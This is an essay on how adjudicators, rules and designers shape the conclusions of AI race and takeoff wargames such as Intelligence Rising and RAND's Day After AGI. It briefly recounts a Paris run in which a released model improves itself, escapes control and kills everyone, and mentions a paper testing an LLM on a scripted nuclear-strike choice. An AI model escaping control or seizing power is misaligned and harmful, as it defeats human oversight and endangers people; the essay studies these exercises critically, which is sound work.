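# How adjudicators and rules shape the conclusions of AI scenario exercises

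## What a scenario exercise is and how it reaches an outcome

A scenario exercise is a structured role-play of a possible future in which the players' decisions change what happens next. Armed forces have used such exercises, which they call wargames, for about two centuries to train officers and test plans. Governments, think tanks and AI forecasters now hold them to study how states and companies might behave as AI systems become much more capable. People play presidents, chief executives and sometimes AI systems, and the organisers then report what they learned. Many of these are race exercises, in which states or companies compete to build advanced AI first. Others concern a takeoff, a period in which AI ability rises quickly, usually because AI speeds up AI research.

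Players decide only part of what happens in a run, which is one complete playing of an exercise. An adjudicator decides what results from their moves, a task wargamers call adjudication. The adjudicator is also known as the umpire, control, the white cell or the game master. Other people write the rules, choose the opening situation and invite the players. If a run ends in war, their decisions and the adjudicator's may have contributed as much to that outcome as the players' moves.

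### One turn of a race exercise

Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players of a widely used AI race exercise, describes a turn that lasts about half an hour. Each team plays the United States, China, Tencent or Alphabet. The teams plan privately and bargain with one another, then each team chooses two actions, one of which it may keep secret, and assigns its AI researchers to projects. The game master rolls six-sided dice, counting a 5 or 6 as a success, and describes how the successes and failures change the world. The teams then plan their next turn from the new position. The game lasts four to six turns.

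People other than the players affected this turn at several points. The designers picked the four teams, listed the technologies that researchers can pursue and gave each die a one-in-three chance of success. The game master decided what a success amounted to, because a roll can show that a propaganda campaign worked but not how much it changed. The adjudicator may also control who hears about the result. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version of a game in which the facilitator gave some results to teams directly and kept others for an update on the state of the world at the start of the next turn. Organisers can also add an inject, which is an event or piece of information that they introduce regardless of what the players have done.

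TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025, describes a run in Paris that gives an idea of how much this can matter. The twelve players were former officials, academics and AI researchers, in teams racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task better, cheaper and faster than a person. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Later, when no team had put resources into safety research, the moderator told the players that an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, and that the world might stand a chance if they could collaborate. The teams kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped control and killed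 everyone with new nanotechnology.

The players in Paris supplied the export ban, the mutual distrust, the neglect of safety and the decision to release the model. They did not supply the link between an export ban and an invasion, the technology schedule that made human-level AI possible by 2027, or the nanotechnology. TIME observed that the people behind the exercise think powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, and that the rules incorporate this view. The run is therefore some evidence of how twelve informed people behave when they distrust each other, but hardly any evidence that releasing such a model would end in extinction, since that part came from the organisers.

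The fewer rules an exercise has, the more the adjudicator decides its outcome. Avin and colleagues ran their early version with no fixed list of actions, and they acknowledged that outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", meaning one person's beliefs about how AI and politics work. In one such run, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent, reports that somebody had built AGI, and China preparing a small city on Mars. The facilitator decided both how technology progressed and what effects the players' actions had, so even a figure as exact as 17.1 percent was the facilitator's judgement.

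### The AI exercises

Four AI exercises come up repeatedly in what follows.

Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as free role-play, with an expert facilitator narrating the results. Its developers later wrote down the roles, resources and ways of resolving actions. According to *Intelligence Rising*, by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, this made runs more consistent and reduced the expertise a facilitator needs. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws general lessons from 43 runs over four years.

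The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. Its tabletop exercise starts partway through that story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. According to its *About Us* page, the team has held more than 30 runs, and most end with someone developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler recalled playing the AI in one run, where its abilities grew at the forecast's pace and a dice roll set its values.

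In the Day After AGI series from RAND, an American research organisation, players act as members of the US National Security Council and advise the President during an AI crisis. Girven, writing for RAND in 2025, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. The series is a borderline case of an exercise because the organisers write both turns in advance, so the players' advice affects the discussion more than the events.

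D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame is the loosest of the four. Teams play AI companies, governments, investors, the public and the AI, and no resource rules limit what a team can declare in a turn. A game designer who joined a test run in Berkeley wrote in *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* that the main limits were the players' imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion. Someone who had played both this and the AI Futures Project's exercise commented that both suffered because the game master only had time for quick, improvised rulings.

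| Exercise | Players | Playing time | Turns | What decides the next state of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | usually 4 to 12 | about 4 hours | about two years each | game master, rules and dice |
| AI Futures Project | 8 to 14 | about 4 hours | one to three months each | facilitator, with dice for uncertain outcomes |
| RAND Day After AGI | 10 to 16 | 2 hours | two | the written scenario |
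| The Endgame | about 40 | about 1.5 hours | three | game master |

### Who does what

The sponsor commissions an exercise and uses its findings. The designer turns the sponsor's question into roles, rules and an opening situation. During play, the facilitator keeps time and encourages participants to speak, and acts as an adjudicator when ruling on what a move leads to. Analysts turn notes from the exercise into findings. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* advises sponsors to state clearly what they want to learn and then leave the designers room to decide how to find it out. It adds that a broad question tends to produce topics for further analysis, while a narrow one more often produces a specific hypothesis.

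In AI exercises, the same person often does several of these jobs. Ross Gruetzemacher helped create Intelligence Rising, moderated the run in Paris and is the lead author of the lessons drawn from the 43 runs. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the facilitator is called "Reality". According to a Montréal group's announcement, *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the facilitator both plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions. Phoenix designed The Endgame and ruled on its moves.

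RAND divides the work among more roles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a facilitator who plays the National Security Advisor, subject experts who brief the players, dedicated notetakers, and analysts who compare the notes from several runs. All of them still work within one project. RAND initiated it, with no outside sponsor setting the question, and paid for it from its own income and philanthropic gifts.

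Combining the jobs is practical because budgets are small and free role-play needs an adjudicator who knows the subject. But someone who believes racing leads to disaster may, without being dishonest, write rules in which it does, decide doubtful cases accordingly, and then report the disaster as a pattern in the runs. Avin and colleagues tried to guard against this with a debrief after each run, in which the facilitator revealed whatever had stayed hidden and players recorded their disagreements with the rulings. The debrief helps less when the players share the facilitator's beliefs.

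### Wargames, tabletop exercises, seminars and simulations

Terms for scenario exercises overlap. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) uses the wargaming scholar Peter Perla's definition, under which a wargame involves no real forces, and players on opposing sides make decisions that both shape events and respond to them. This excludes command-post exercises, in which staff work with real equipment, and computer simulations that run without players. A simulation can give far more detailed results than people around a table, but setting one up takes specialists and a lot of data, and its outcomes depend on its programmers' assumptions.

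Turnitsa also distinguishes two kinds of wargame played by hand. In a seminar wargame, participants discuss a situation and propose courses of action, and referees use their expertise to judge what would follow. There are few rules, and the group can go back and try a different choice. A tabletop wargame has a map or grid, pieces, and written rules for movement and combat, so more of the judgement happens before play starts.

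EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* defines a tabletop exercise in emergency planning as an informal meeting where members of an emergency team discuss their roles and responses. RAND's series is close to this, since all the players are on one side and nobody plays the opponent. The AI Futures Project uses the same label for an event with rival teams and dice, which is much closer to a wargame. Readers can therefore learn little from the label about how an exercise reached its outcome. It is more useful to know whether there were live opponents and who decided the results.

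### What an exercise is for

Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, distinguishes four purposes for policy games. The first is to explore a system by finding out which actors and connections matter in a poorly understood problem. RAND's series mostly does this. The second is to compare conditions by running the same exercise with one thing changed, such as with and without an export ban. The third is to generate new options, which requires players who are free to invent them. The fourth is to evaluate a choice by testing an existing plan against opponents who look for its weaknesses.

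These purposes call for conflicting designs, because the more freedom an exercise allows for invention, the harder its runs are to compare. RAND ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times, but each run had different players and the team made small changes to the scenario along the way. If two of those runs had gone differently, nobody could have told which of these differences was responsible.

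Teaching differs from all of these aims because its result is a change in the players. A teacher who wants students to feel how quickly a crisis can escalate may reasonably push the crisis along, but a researcher who does so spoils the evidence. Intelligence Rising is used for both teaching and research. CSER lists three functions for it: making radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, passing on lessons from research on AI governance, and studying how the participants think about such futures. Only the last is research, and its subject is the participants. In Paris, Gruetzemacher wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong, and by that standard the run succeeded. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues also draw strategic lessons from runs of this exercise, and an adjudicator's wish to convey urgency could bias those lessons.

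### Four kinds of conclusion

Reports on exercises make claims of very different strength, often in the same paragraph. The weakest claim is that something can happen. A single run may be enough to support it, if the run reveals a possibility that the organisers had overlooked and each step towards it is believable. In the test of The Endgame, three people playing the public spent two rounds grumbling and then attempted something like a coup against the US government. This result is useful to anyone who had assumed that the public would be passive. But an adjudicator can allow things that would not happen in reality, so a run does not show that an event is possible if the event happened only because of a generous ruling.

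A claim about why something happens needs evidence of the players' reasons. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, sees the main value of wargaming in the behaviour and choices that lead to an outcome. In RAND's Robot Insurgency runs, for example, players faced a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. They favoured a forceful response if China was responsible but rapid cooperation with China if a rogue AI was, so they could not act decisively until they knew. The designers made attribution a likely subject of discussion by withholding the attacker's identity, but the players themselves worked out how their response should depend on it.

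Estimating how often an outcome occurs takes many runs. Smith and colleagues reported that players in all four Robot Insurgency runs tried to shut down machines that the attack might have infected. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for four out of four is about 40 to 100 percent. If players had done so in 43 out of 43 runs, the lower end would be about 92 percent. Even then, the estimate would apply only to runs with similar players, rules and adjudicators. More runs under the same adjudicator make the estimate more precise, but they don't show what a different adjudicator would have produced.

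The strongest claim is that something will happen, and readers easily infer it from weaker ones. Intelligence Rising's developers wrote that "a race dynamic generally emerges between tech firms", which describes how often this happened in their runs. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) said that the project "validates growing alarm" that runaway competition will drive reckless adoption of unsafe technology. Moving from the first statement to the second assumes that real firms would behave as the players did, under pressures like those in the rules.

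Most specialists, including the Hoover Institution, reject using wargames for prediction, though there is some evidence in favour of it. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people who acted out the parties to a conflict predicted the real decisions much more accurately than people who only tried to imagine themselves in those positions. This supports role-play, but it concerns what parties decide in a conflict. An AI exercise that covers ten years also depends on how capable the AI becomes and what it does, and players cannot discover either by acting. Similarly, War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says that military games cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. Someone has to supply the weapon's performance as an input to the game, and the same is true of the AI's capabilities and behaviour.

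## How adjudicators influence outcomes

An adjudicator often has to decide within a few minutes how the world responds to a move, and the method of adjudication determines how much freedom they have. Suppose in a race exercise the player acting as US president orders federal agents to seize the data centres of the country's leading AI company. The player running the company objects and urges its engineers to walk out. Someone must decide whether the engineers keep working, whether the government can run the company's models without them, and how much of this China learns.

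### One move under five methods

Under rigid adjudication, as Turnitsa defines it, the result given by the rules stands even if the referee disagrees with it. For example, a seizure might succeed on a roll of 3 or more on a six-sided die, a two-in-three chance, and give the government half of the company's computing power. In a deterministic version, the government would get that half every time, without a roll. Two adjudicators who read the rule correctly and see the same roll will reach the same result. But the engineers' walkout has no effect unless the designer anticipated it, and if the rules don't cover seizures, the player may not be able to attempt one.

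Under free adjudication, the adjudicator listens to the players and describes what happens. Given the same moves, one adjudicator might rule that half the engineers resign, research stops for six months and China catches up. Another might rule that the engineers stay and the government speeds up research by pooling several companies' computing power. Both accounts are believable, but the American team starts the next turn desperate under the first and dominant under the second. This is an umpire effect, the part of a difference in outcomes that comes from who adjudicated rather than what the players did.

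Many exercises mix the two methods. The adjudicator could look up the captured computing power in a table and judge the engineers' response personally, or set the chance that they stay at 70 percent and roll dice. Rolling dice stops the adjudicator from simply picking a favourite result, but still leaves a good deal to judgement. In *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of teaching slides from the British armed forces' wargaming school, Mouat (2025) asks what success looks like when a move with a 70 percent chance succeeds, and includes an "unfortunate success" among the answers. An example would be a government that holds the buildings but has nobody able to run the models.

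Players can also settle the result by consensus, which Turnitsa calls open adjudication. They discuss the strengths and weaknesses of each side's action until they agree. This draws on everyone's knowledge but takes a lot of time. The players also have a stake in the outcome. The company's player wants the seizure to fail, for example, so the result may depend on who argues best or outranks the others.

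A matrix game, a format invented by Chris Engle, gives this argument a fixed form. The president's player offers reasons why the seizure should work, for instance that agents control the sites and nobody can move the hardware. Opponents answer that few officials know how to operate it. The referee then sets a probability, say 60 percent, and rolls dice. The referee's judgement is limited to a single number, given after everyone has heard the reasons, so an outsider can later assess whether it was sensible. The number will still be poor if nobody at the table thought of the most important consideration.

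Prussian officers faced the choice between rigid and free adjudication in the nineteenth century. Their army's wargame, Kriegsspiel, used rules that Georg von Reisswitz published in 1824. These included tables for results such as the losses from musket fire at a given range, so an officer could check a ruling he doubted. But umpires had to master long rules, play was slow, and the tables were poorly suited to events like a misunderstood order. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the tables and letting an experienced umpire decide. Free Kriegsspiel was faster, and the umpire could turn each ruling into a lesson. However, the same attack might have a different result under a different umpire. That was acceptable in training, since many of the umpires had recently fought a war against France and the players were there to learn from them, but nobody who adjudicates an AI exercise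 has comparable experience of a takeoff.

### The adjudicator as a player

Stephen Downes-Martin of the US Naval War College thought that this lack of experience changed the adjudicator's role. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013) concludes that when an exercise deals with a new strategic problem, its adjudicators are "dominant players" rather than impartial controllers. Downes-Martin's 2011 conference talk of the same name explains the reasoning in more detail.

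Downes-Martin's argument starts from the shortage of data. When small units fight, adjudicators know the ballistics and have records of many similar fights, so they can work out the range of possible results and roll dice to choose one. For an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, he says, the number of past cases is roughly zero. Adjudicators must first decide what could happen and then what did happen, relying only on their own beliefs and those of their advisers. He doubts that the advisers help much, because the problem is new to them too, and asks why they weren't made the players if they really do understand it better than the players.

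Adjudicators' rulings steer later play. Adjudicators choose results partly to confront players with the problems the sponsor wants studied, and they decide what to tell each team. Players can respond only to the situation the adjudicator describes. If the adjudicator rules that engineers have resigned, putting the American team behind, that team may consider sabotaging China's data centres, an idea it might never have raised otherwise. An analyst who recorded only the players' decisions would report that Americans who fall behind turn to sabotage, and would miss that the adjudicator's ruling put them behind.

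Small differences in judgement can also build up over a run. Suppose an outcome requires one uncertain development to occur in each of four turns. Players would probably accept an estimate of either 60 or 80 percent in any single turn. An adjudicator who uses 60 percent will produce the outcome in 13 percent of runs (0.6⁴), while one who uses 80 percent will produce it in 41 percent. Over six turns, the figures are 5 and 26 percent.

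Downes-Martin also claims that players' decisions are a poor guide to what they would do in reality. This claim rests on research showing that people cannot reliably estimate how they would have behaved with different information. This part of the argument seems weaker, because players act on information they are given rather than estimating how they would behave. The role-play research that Avin and colleagues cite suggests that decisions made this way have some predictive value. The conclusion about adjudicators does not depend on this claim.

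The proposed remedy has two parts. First, analysts should treat adjudicators and their advisers as players and study their decisions too. Second, organisers should examine why players acted, what message each move was meant to send and what message opponents received. The hypothesis is that beliefs change slowly, so they carry over to real crises better than particular decisions do. The Naval War College built a 2009 nuclear wargame around comparing intended and received messages. It did not analyse the adjudicators, although Downes-Martin thought the design could easily include them, so the talk does not report a test of the first part, which addresses the umpire effect.

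In the case of the seizure, the adjudicator would briefly record how likely the engineers were to resign and why, which other results seemed possible, and whether the wish for a more interesting next turn influenced the choice. This record would let readers see which parts of the story came from the adjudicator and let other experts disagree with them, but it would not make the ruling correct or reduce its influence on later play.

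### Experts, fixed rules and appeals

People with relevant knowledge judge better than people without it, even though no two events are identical, so a wargamer might object that Downes-Martin underrates experts. On the data-centre seizure, an engineer could estimate how long a restart takes, and a lawyer could recall that President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 and that the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. But another lawyer could recall that the government ran the railways for more than two years from 1917. The adjudicator's ruling depends on which case a seizure in the middle of an AI race would resemble, and the experts don't know that even though they know both cases well.

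So expertise is stronger on some parts of a single move than on others. Mouat lists politics, morale, influence, cyber operations and deeply held beliefs among the things that nobody can measure, while weapons have trials and firing records behind them. In *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches*, Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) report on a meeting of about forty wargamers. Participants found physical attacks relatively easy to adjudicate but struggled with effects on public opinion, largely because no rules or tables exist for the impact of information operations. AI race exercises raise many questions of this kind, such as whether a public will tolerate mass unemployment or whether a rival government will believe a warning. Experts narrow the range of plausible answers, but adjudicators still choose within that range based on their own beliefs.

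Fixed rules move the judgement from the adjudicator to the designer. Whoever chose the two-in-three chance in the seizure rule probably had no more evidence than an adjudicator would have had on the day. A bad rule does as much damage as a bad adjudicator, but it is much easier to find because the number is written down before anyone plays and stays the same in every run. Critics can challenge it, and organisers can replace it with one in three and play again.

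Under free adjudication, players can guard against errors by challenging rulings. This works when a player knows something the adjudicator does not and there is time to argue. It works less well when a ruling depends on hidden information, because players cannot dispute what they have not heard. Players also have more reason to dispute rulings that hurt them than rulings that help them. Some of the remaining errors come to light in the debrief, but by then players have based several turns on them.

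Challenges can also make a ruling worse, especially when they come from someone powerful. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) warned that bosses, players and sponsors can all damage an exercise's quality. The best-known story comes from Japan's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway, which two Japanese naval officers, Fuchida Mitsuo and Okumiya Masatake, described after the war in their book *Midway*. In early May 1942, officers of the Combined Fleet played through the planned operation aboard the battleship Yamato, with the fleet's chief of staff, Ugaki Matome, presiding. When land-based American planes attacked the Japanese carriers in the game, Okumiya, serving as an umpire, rolled dice and ruled that they had scored nine hits and sunk the Akagi and the Kaga. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which left only the Kaga sunk, and that ship was back in play for the next stage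 of the exercise. A month later, American forces destroyed both ships and two more carriers in the real battle.

There are good reasons to doubt the popular version of this story, in which an arrogant commander ignored a warning. The account comes partly from the umpire whom Ugaki overruled, and it was published after Ugaki's death. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully showed in *Shattered Sword* (2005) that Fuchida's version of the battle is wrong on important points. Ugaki's ruling was also closer to what happened than the dice were. Planes based on Midway attacked the Japanese carriers repeatedly on the morning of 4 June and hit none of them; dive-bombers from American carriers did the damage. Nine hits might not have changed the plan anyway, since the fleet's commander, Yamamoto, had already forced it through against opposition.

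The Kaga's return may have had an innocent purpose, too. Officers need a fleet to rehearse the next operation, and Downes-Martin describes adjudicators choosing results to set up the next problem. The result becomes misleading when somebody later cites the exercise as evidence that the fleet would survive. Similarly, the facilitator of an AI exercise might keep a failing company in the race so that its players have something to do, which becomes misleading if the organisers then report that the race stayed close.

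### How large the umpire effect is

Published measurements of the umpire effect are scarce, and the published accounts of the four AI exercises include none. This is surprising, because a basic test would be cheap. Organisers could write down twenty moves from past runs, give them to several adjudicators who work separately, and ask each for a result on a common scale, such as how many months of lead the United States has afterwards. Analysts could then describe each answer as

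y = m + a + e

where m is the average effect of the move, a is the adjudicator's general tendency to rule high or low, and e is whatever remains. If a varies a lot between adjudicators, some of them favour the United States across the board. The remainder mixes two things: disagreements about particular moves, which are also part of the umpire effect, and plain inconsistency. Asking each adjudicator to rule on a few moves twice would separate them.

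The adjudicators would have to answer in numbers. Mouat notes that English has no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 percent chance of success, so two adjudicators who both call a seizure "risky" may mean quite different odds. Close agreement would show that replacing one adjudicator with another makes little difference, but they might agree because they have read the same forecasts. Language models could rule on the same moves thousands of times, though agreement among their rulings would be weak evidence about human adjudicators.

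This test would still miss how rulings shape later decisions. To measure that, organisers would have to stop a run after a disputed move, give different groups of players different rulings, and let each group continue. If the groups that heard about the resignations turned to sabotage and the others did not, the ruling would have caused the difference. Each ruling would need several groups because groups vary anyway, which probably explains why nobody does this routinely.

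The umpire effect extends to players' decisions, because players respond to earlier results. Only first-turn decisions come before any ruling, and even those depend on the opening scenario. Some wargamers would call the effect a distraction. At the forum that Burns and colleagues describe, Pete Pellegrino said that if you focus on adjudicated results more than on players' decisions, you have "your eye on the wrong ball". This is sound advice on what to study, but following it does not remove the umpire effect.

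Reid Pauly's research on Cold War wargames suggests that players with strong enough convictions can resist a good deal of prompting from adjudicators. Pauly studied records of American political-military exercises in which senior officials played. The control team sometimes asked players directly whether they would use nuclear weapons, but the players remained reluctant even when such weapons would have given them an advantage.

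In one of the rare exceptions, a team playing the Soviet Union submitted a pre-emptive nuclear strike as a contingency plan. The strike was recorded as a decision to use nuclear weapons, although the team never got the chance to give the order. A member of the audience suggested that the game's mechanics may have produced this result, and that control should have asked the team whether it wanted to go ahead, since drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. If so, the result largely reflected how control handled the plan, not when leaders would use nuclear weapons. AI exercises run the same risk whenever a team says that it would shut down a model or bomb a data centre under certain conditions. The adjudicator has to choose between treating the statement as an order and asking the team again when those conditions are met.

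### The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising comes closer than most AI exercises to the openness that Downes-Martin asked for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose that the three people who facilitated the runs had also designed the game, and that they held different views on nationalising AI companies and on AI safety. They acknowledge that this influenced the narratives of the runs. The same people then wrote up the findings. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, a study of how military wargames fail, warn that having one participant fill several roles can cause problems.

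Readers of such a disclosure learn that a bias exists but not how large it is. In Intelligence Rising, dice decide many research results, which limits the facilitator's influence over them, but the facilitator has to judge what open-ended moves such as nationalisation achieve, and bias can enter there. A facilitator who thinks that governments run technology projects badly will tend to rule that a seizure slows research. The players learn from this and leave the remaining companies alone. An analyst who later counts nationalisations will find few and may conclude that governments dislike the idea, when the players avoided it because of the facilitator's rulings.

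A facilitator's rulings can also affect how players treat safety. The developers report that company teams stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. If a facilitator rules early on that safety research has achieved little, a sensible player will stop putting resources into it. The reported neglect could still be realistic, because players do feel commercial pressure in the game. But readers need to know what the teams were told about the returns on safety work before treating the neglect as the teams' own choice.

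| Reported pattern | What the players chose | What the facilitator, rules or dice supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally | what to tell officials, where to assign researchers | what earlier safety work had achieved |
| Several teams reach radically transformative AI at about the same time | which technologies to pursue | how fast research advanced, what counted as arrival |
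| The side that is losing uses force to stop the winner deploying its AI | whether to attack | how far behind the losing side believed it was |

Near-simultaneous arrival is the weakest evidence about real companies, because it depends most on choices that players did not make. The decision to attack is more informative, because a player had to make it. But it shows what people do when a facilitator tells them they are about to lose for good, and real leaders may never be told this so plainly.

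The three facilitators disagree about whether safety research is promising, so comparing their runs could help show whether their views on that question affected the results. If companies neglected safety equally often under facilitators on both sides, those views probably did not cause the neglect. Publishing the results by facilitator would let readers check. The comparison would be rough, since an even split of 43 runs gives each facilitator about 14, and with so few runs a gap of up to roughly 37 percentage points between two facilitators could arise by chance. Different facilitators may also have had different kinds of players. The comparison also cannot detect the influence of any belief that all three share. Because adjudicators may share beliefs, 43 runs under the same few adjudicators provide less evidence than 43 independent runs.

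### The game master in The Endgame

*Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes the game master's discretion as the most critical limit on what players could do in The Endgame. A team playing OpenAI could announce a new model, and a team playing China could announce cyberattacks on the United States, but Phoenix, the game master, decided whether the announcements came true.

The game master could have given each ruling only brief thought. About 40 players in teams of three make some 13 teams, which take about 39 turns over three rounds. If the game master had spent the entire hour and a half on rulings, each turn would have received a little over two minutes. In practice, the players needed most of that time to plan and bargain. The public's attempted coup against the US government, the most surprising event of the run, was never resolved.

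The game master also influenced play before making any ruling, because players could not tell what Phoenix would permit. The game designer who wrote the account wondered whether a team could build chip factories in the Texas desert as its action, and whether it could do something else in the same turn. Players have to guess, and a cautious one will propose only what the game master seems likely to accept. The ideas they drop go unrecorded, so even a complete record of Phoenix's rulings, of the sort Downes-Martin recommends, would understate how much Phoenix shaped the run. A survey after each round about what players had considered and rejected would recover some of those ideas.

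Nobody can now separate Phoenix's contribution from the players' by comparing runs. The Berkeley session was a preview for an event with AI executives, and Phoenix did not plan to run the game again after that event. The war between the United States and China that broke out early in the session is therefore a single result, from one group of players under one game master's rulings. It may have been a natural result of the countries' rivalry, or it may have happened because attackers suffered no losses unless the game master imposed them.

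As a remedy, the game designer proposed giving every team limited stocks of chip-making capacity, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital, and deducting from these stocks for each action. A company that wanted a new model would need enough engineers and computing power to train it, whatever the game master thought. This would take many decisions away from the game master and make runs easier to compare. But someone would have to decide, before play starts, how many engineers a model requires and how much of each resource a war uses up.

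## How rules limit what players can do and find

Rules are set before play starts, such as "each team may take two actions a turn", while rulings are decisions an adjudicator makes during play, such as "half the engineers resign". Weuve and colleagues list rules and procedures as one of ten elements of a wargame, separate from its scenario, models and participants.

A bad rule creates the same pattern in every run, so repeating the exercise makes the pattern look more convincing. Comparing adjudicators will not expose the problem, since they all apply the same rule. A reader can learn more by checking, for each reported finding, whether the rules gave players a realistic way to produce a different one. If they did not, the finding is circular because it restates an assumption built into the exercise.

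### What a rule can produce by itself

If a race exercise has only an American team and a Chinese team, the analysts can report that the future of AI depended on US-China relations, whatever the players do. Because nobody played a European regulator or a chip manufacturer, neither could have changed the outcome.

The four teams in Intelligence Rising represent two states and two companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues tried other teams in early free-form runs and found that those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it had few moves available and rarely changed the outcome. This is some evidence for keeping the list short, although the facilitator in those runs also decided how much the extra teams could achieve. The short list left out start-ups, which the developers later acknowledged were producing the most innovative AI. The game brought them in only as outside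 shocks. *AGI Development Role Playing Game*, a player's write-up, describes a variant that adds a team for the AI alignment community, the researchers who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Players of that variant might conclude that these researchers matter a great deal, but players of the four-team version have little chance to reach that conclusion.

Rules about which moves players can make may also suggest moves to them. Intelligence Rising lets teams propose almost any policy, but it has an optional rule called the defection check. After teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator secretly asks each one whether it will comply or cheat, and indicates how easy cheating would be. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheats. Teams are free to comply, but the rule prompts every team to consider cheating, and only one has to cheat to produce this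 result. If each of four teams independently had a 30 percent chance of cheating, at least one would cheat on 76 percent of treaties (1 − 0.7⁴), even though most teams kept their word. Without the check, a team would have to think of cheating for itself and might have to use an action to do it.

Rules also limit how many actions players can take. A government in Intelligence Rising gets two policy actions a turn, or eight to twelve in a whole run. The designers intended this limit to make attention scarce. New AI applications create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can use their actions to reduce. If companies create three concerns a turn and the government can deal with two, the backlog grows by one each turn, however well the government chooses its actions. Research uses a separate allocation, so companies can advance the technology without giving up either of their actions.

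One pattern reported from the 43 runs is that government policy is slow and reactive. The rules alone could produce most of this. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for states unless governments act early. But the players' choices also contributed. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance even when companies were pursuing large-scale automation of jobs, and the limit on actions did not make them choose those subjects.

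Rules can settle a question in advance by making some moves harder than others. The developers report that complete nationalisation of AI companies is acceptable in China but not in the West. When an American team tried it, facilitators required extra dice checks, for example to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. If each roll has an even chance of success, adding a second roll cuts the overall chance from a half to a quarter. The added difficulty may well be realistic, but it reflects the designers' view of American politics rather than a finding from play. If facilitators rule on the same kind of move in the same way every time, they have in effect added a rule.

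The rule that says when play stops affects how long agreements last. Suppose a team gains g by breaking an agreement and then loses L in each remaining turn because others retaliate. With k turns left, cheating pays if

g > kL

On the last turn k is zero, so any gain is enough to make betrayal worthwhile. A known final turn can therefore cause a wave of betrayals by itself. Negotiations in Intelligence Rising often collapse into cyberattacks or military conflict in the closing minutes, as this reasoning would predict. Organisers can weaken the effect by ending play at a random point. If there is always a 75 percent chance of another turn, players can expect three more on average, however long they have been playing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) takes the opposite approach for an experiment. It scripts nine rounds of a crisis, then asks a language model for a move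 in the tenth and last, where the rules always make launching nuclear weapons the best move.

Finally, designers have to define winning, and their definition affects how readily players cooperate. If only one team can win, players will probably find cooperation difficult. War Room's *Wargaming for Catastrophe* describes the opposite design, using the board game Pandemic, in which players have different roles but all win or lose together. Players of Pandemic would be foolish not to cooperate, so their cooperation is little evidence that real governments would do the same. The online version of Intelligence Rising falls between these designs, because each team has its own formal victory conditions but everyone loses under certain conditions. Its developers describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain tends to be another's loss although no rule requires it.

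### Races, blocs and hoarding in Intelligence Rising

Three patterns reported from the game depend on the rules to very different degrees: resource hoarding, the formation of national blocs and racing between companies.

The rules made it almost inevitable that players would hoard talent, the resource they need to make progress. Players advance along a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries they need before they can pursue others. In the online version, the tree has four levels, and the last contains radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Talent in that version stands for researchers, data and computing power combined. In the first tabletop version, each unit of talent gave a team one die with a one-in-three chance of success, so a team with six units could expect two successes a turn and a team with three units only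 one. A team that ignored talent would therefore be playing badly. Avin and colleagues explained that they made talent scarce to explore competition, and that the resulting tension pushes players towards more creative solutions.

The game tracks each team's soft, hard and cyber power (roughly, its influence, military strength and hacking ability). These numbers help determine whether moves succeed, and they also count towards victory. The scoring therefore rewards states that build up their forces.

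How players acquire talent is more informative than that they want it. Some company teams poached researchers from competitors, which leaves the total number of researchers unchanged. Tencent created university scholarships, which enlarge the total, and the US government issued more visas to AI researchers, which may only move people between countries. The rules reward all of these methods, so readers could learn something about the players from how often they chose each one. The published study gives examples but no such count.

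The teams could easily have formed alliances other than national blocs. Four teams can split into two pairs in three ways: by country, with governments against companies, or with each government allied to the other country's company. The rules as described don't forbid the second or third arrangement, and Avin and colleagues had seen several kinds of coalition hold in earlier runs, including alliances between governments. In the later runs, however, the players representing China and its technology company spent most of their turns together at one table, although the organisers had presented them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate.

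The players therefore created the blocs, but they drew on their own ideas about China. Few had first-hand knowledge of how a Chinese company deals with its government, so the pattern is better evidence of what Western participants believe than of what Tencent would do. The list of teams also made the choice easier, because every company had a home government to turn to. A Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, with customers on both sides, would have had a harder decision.

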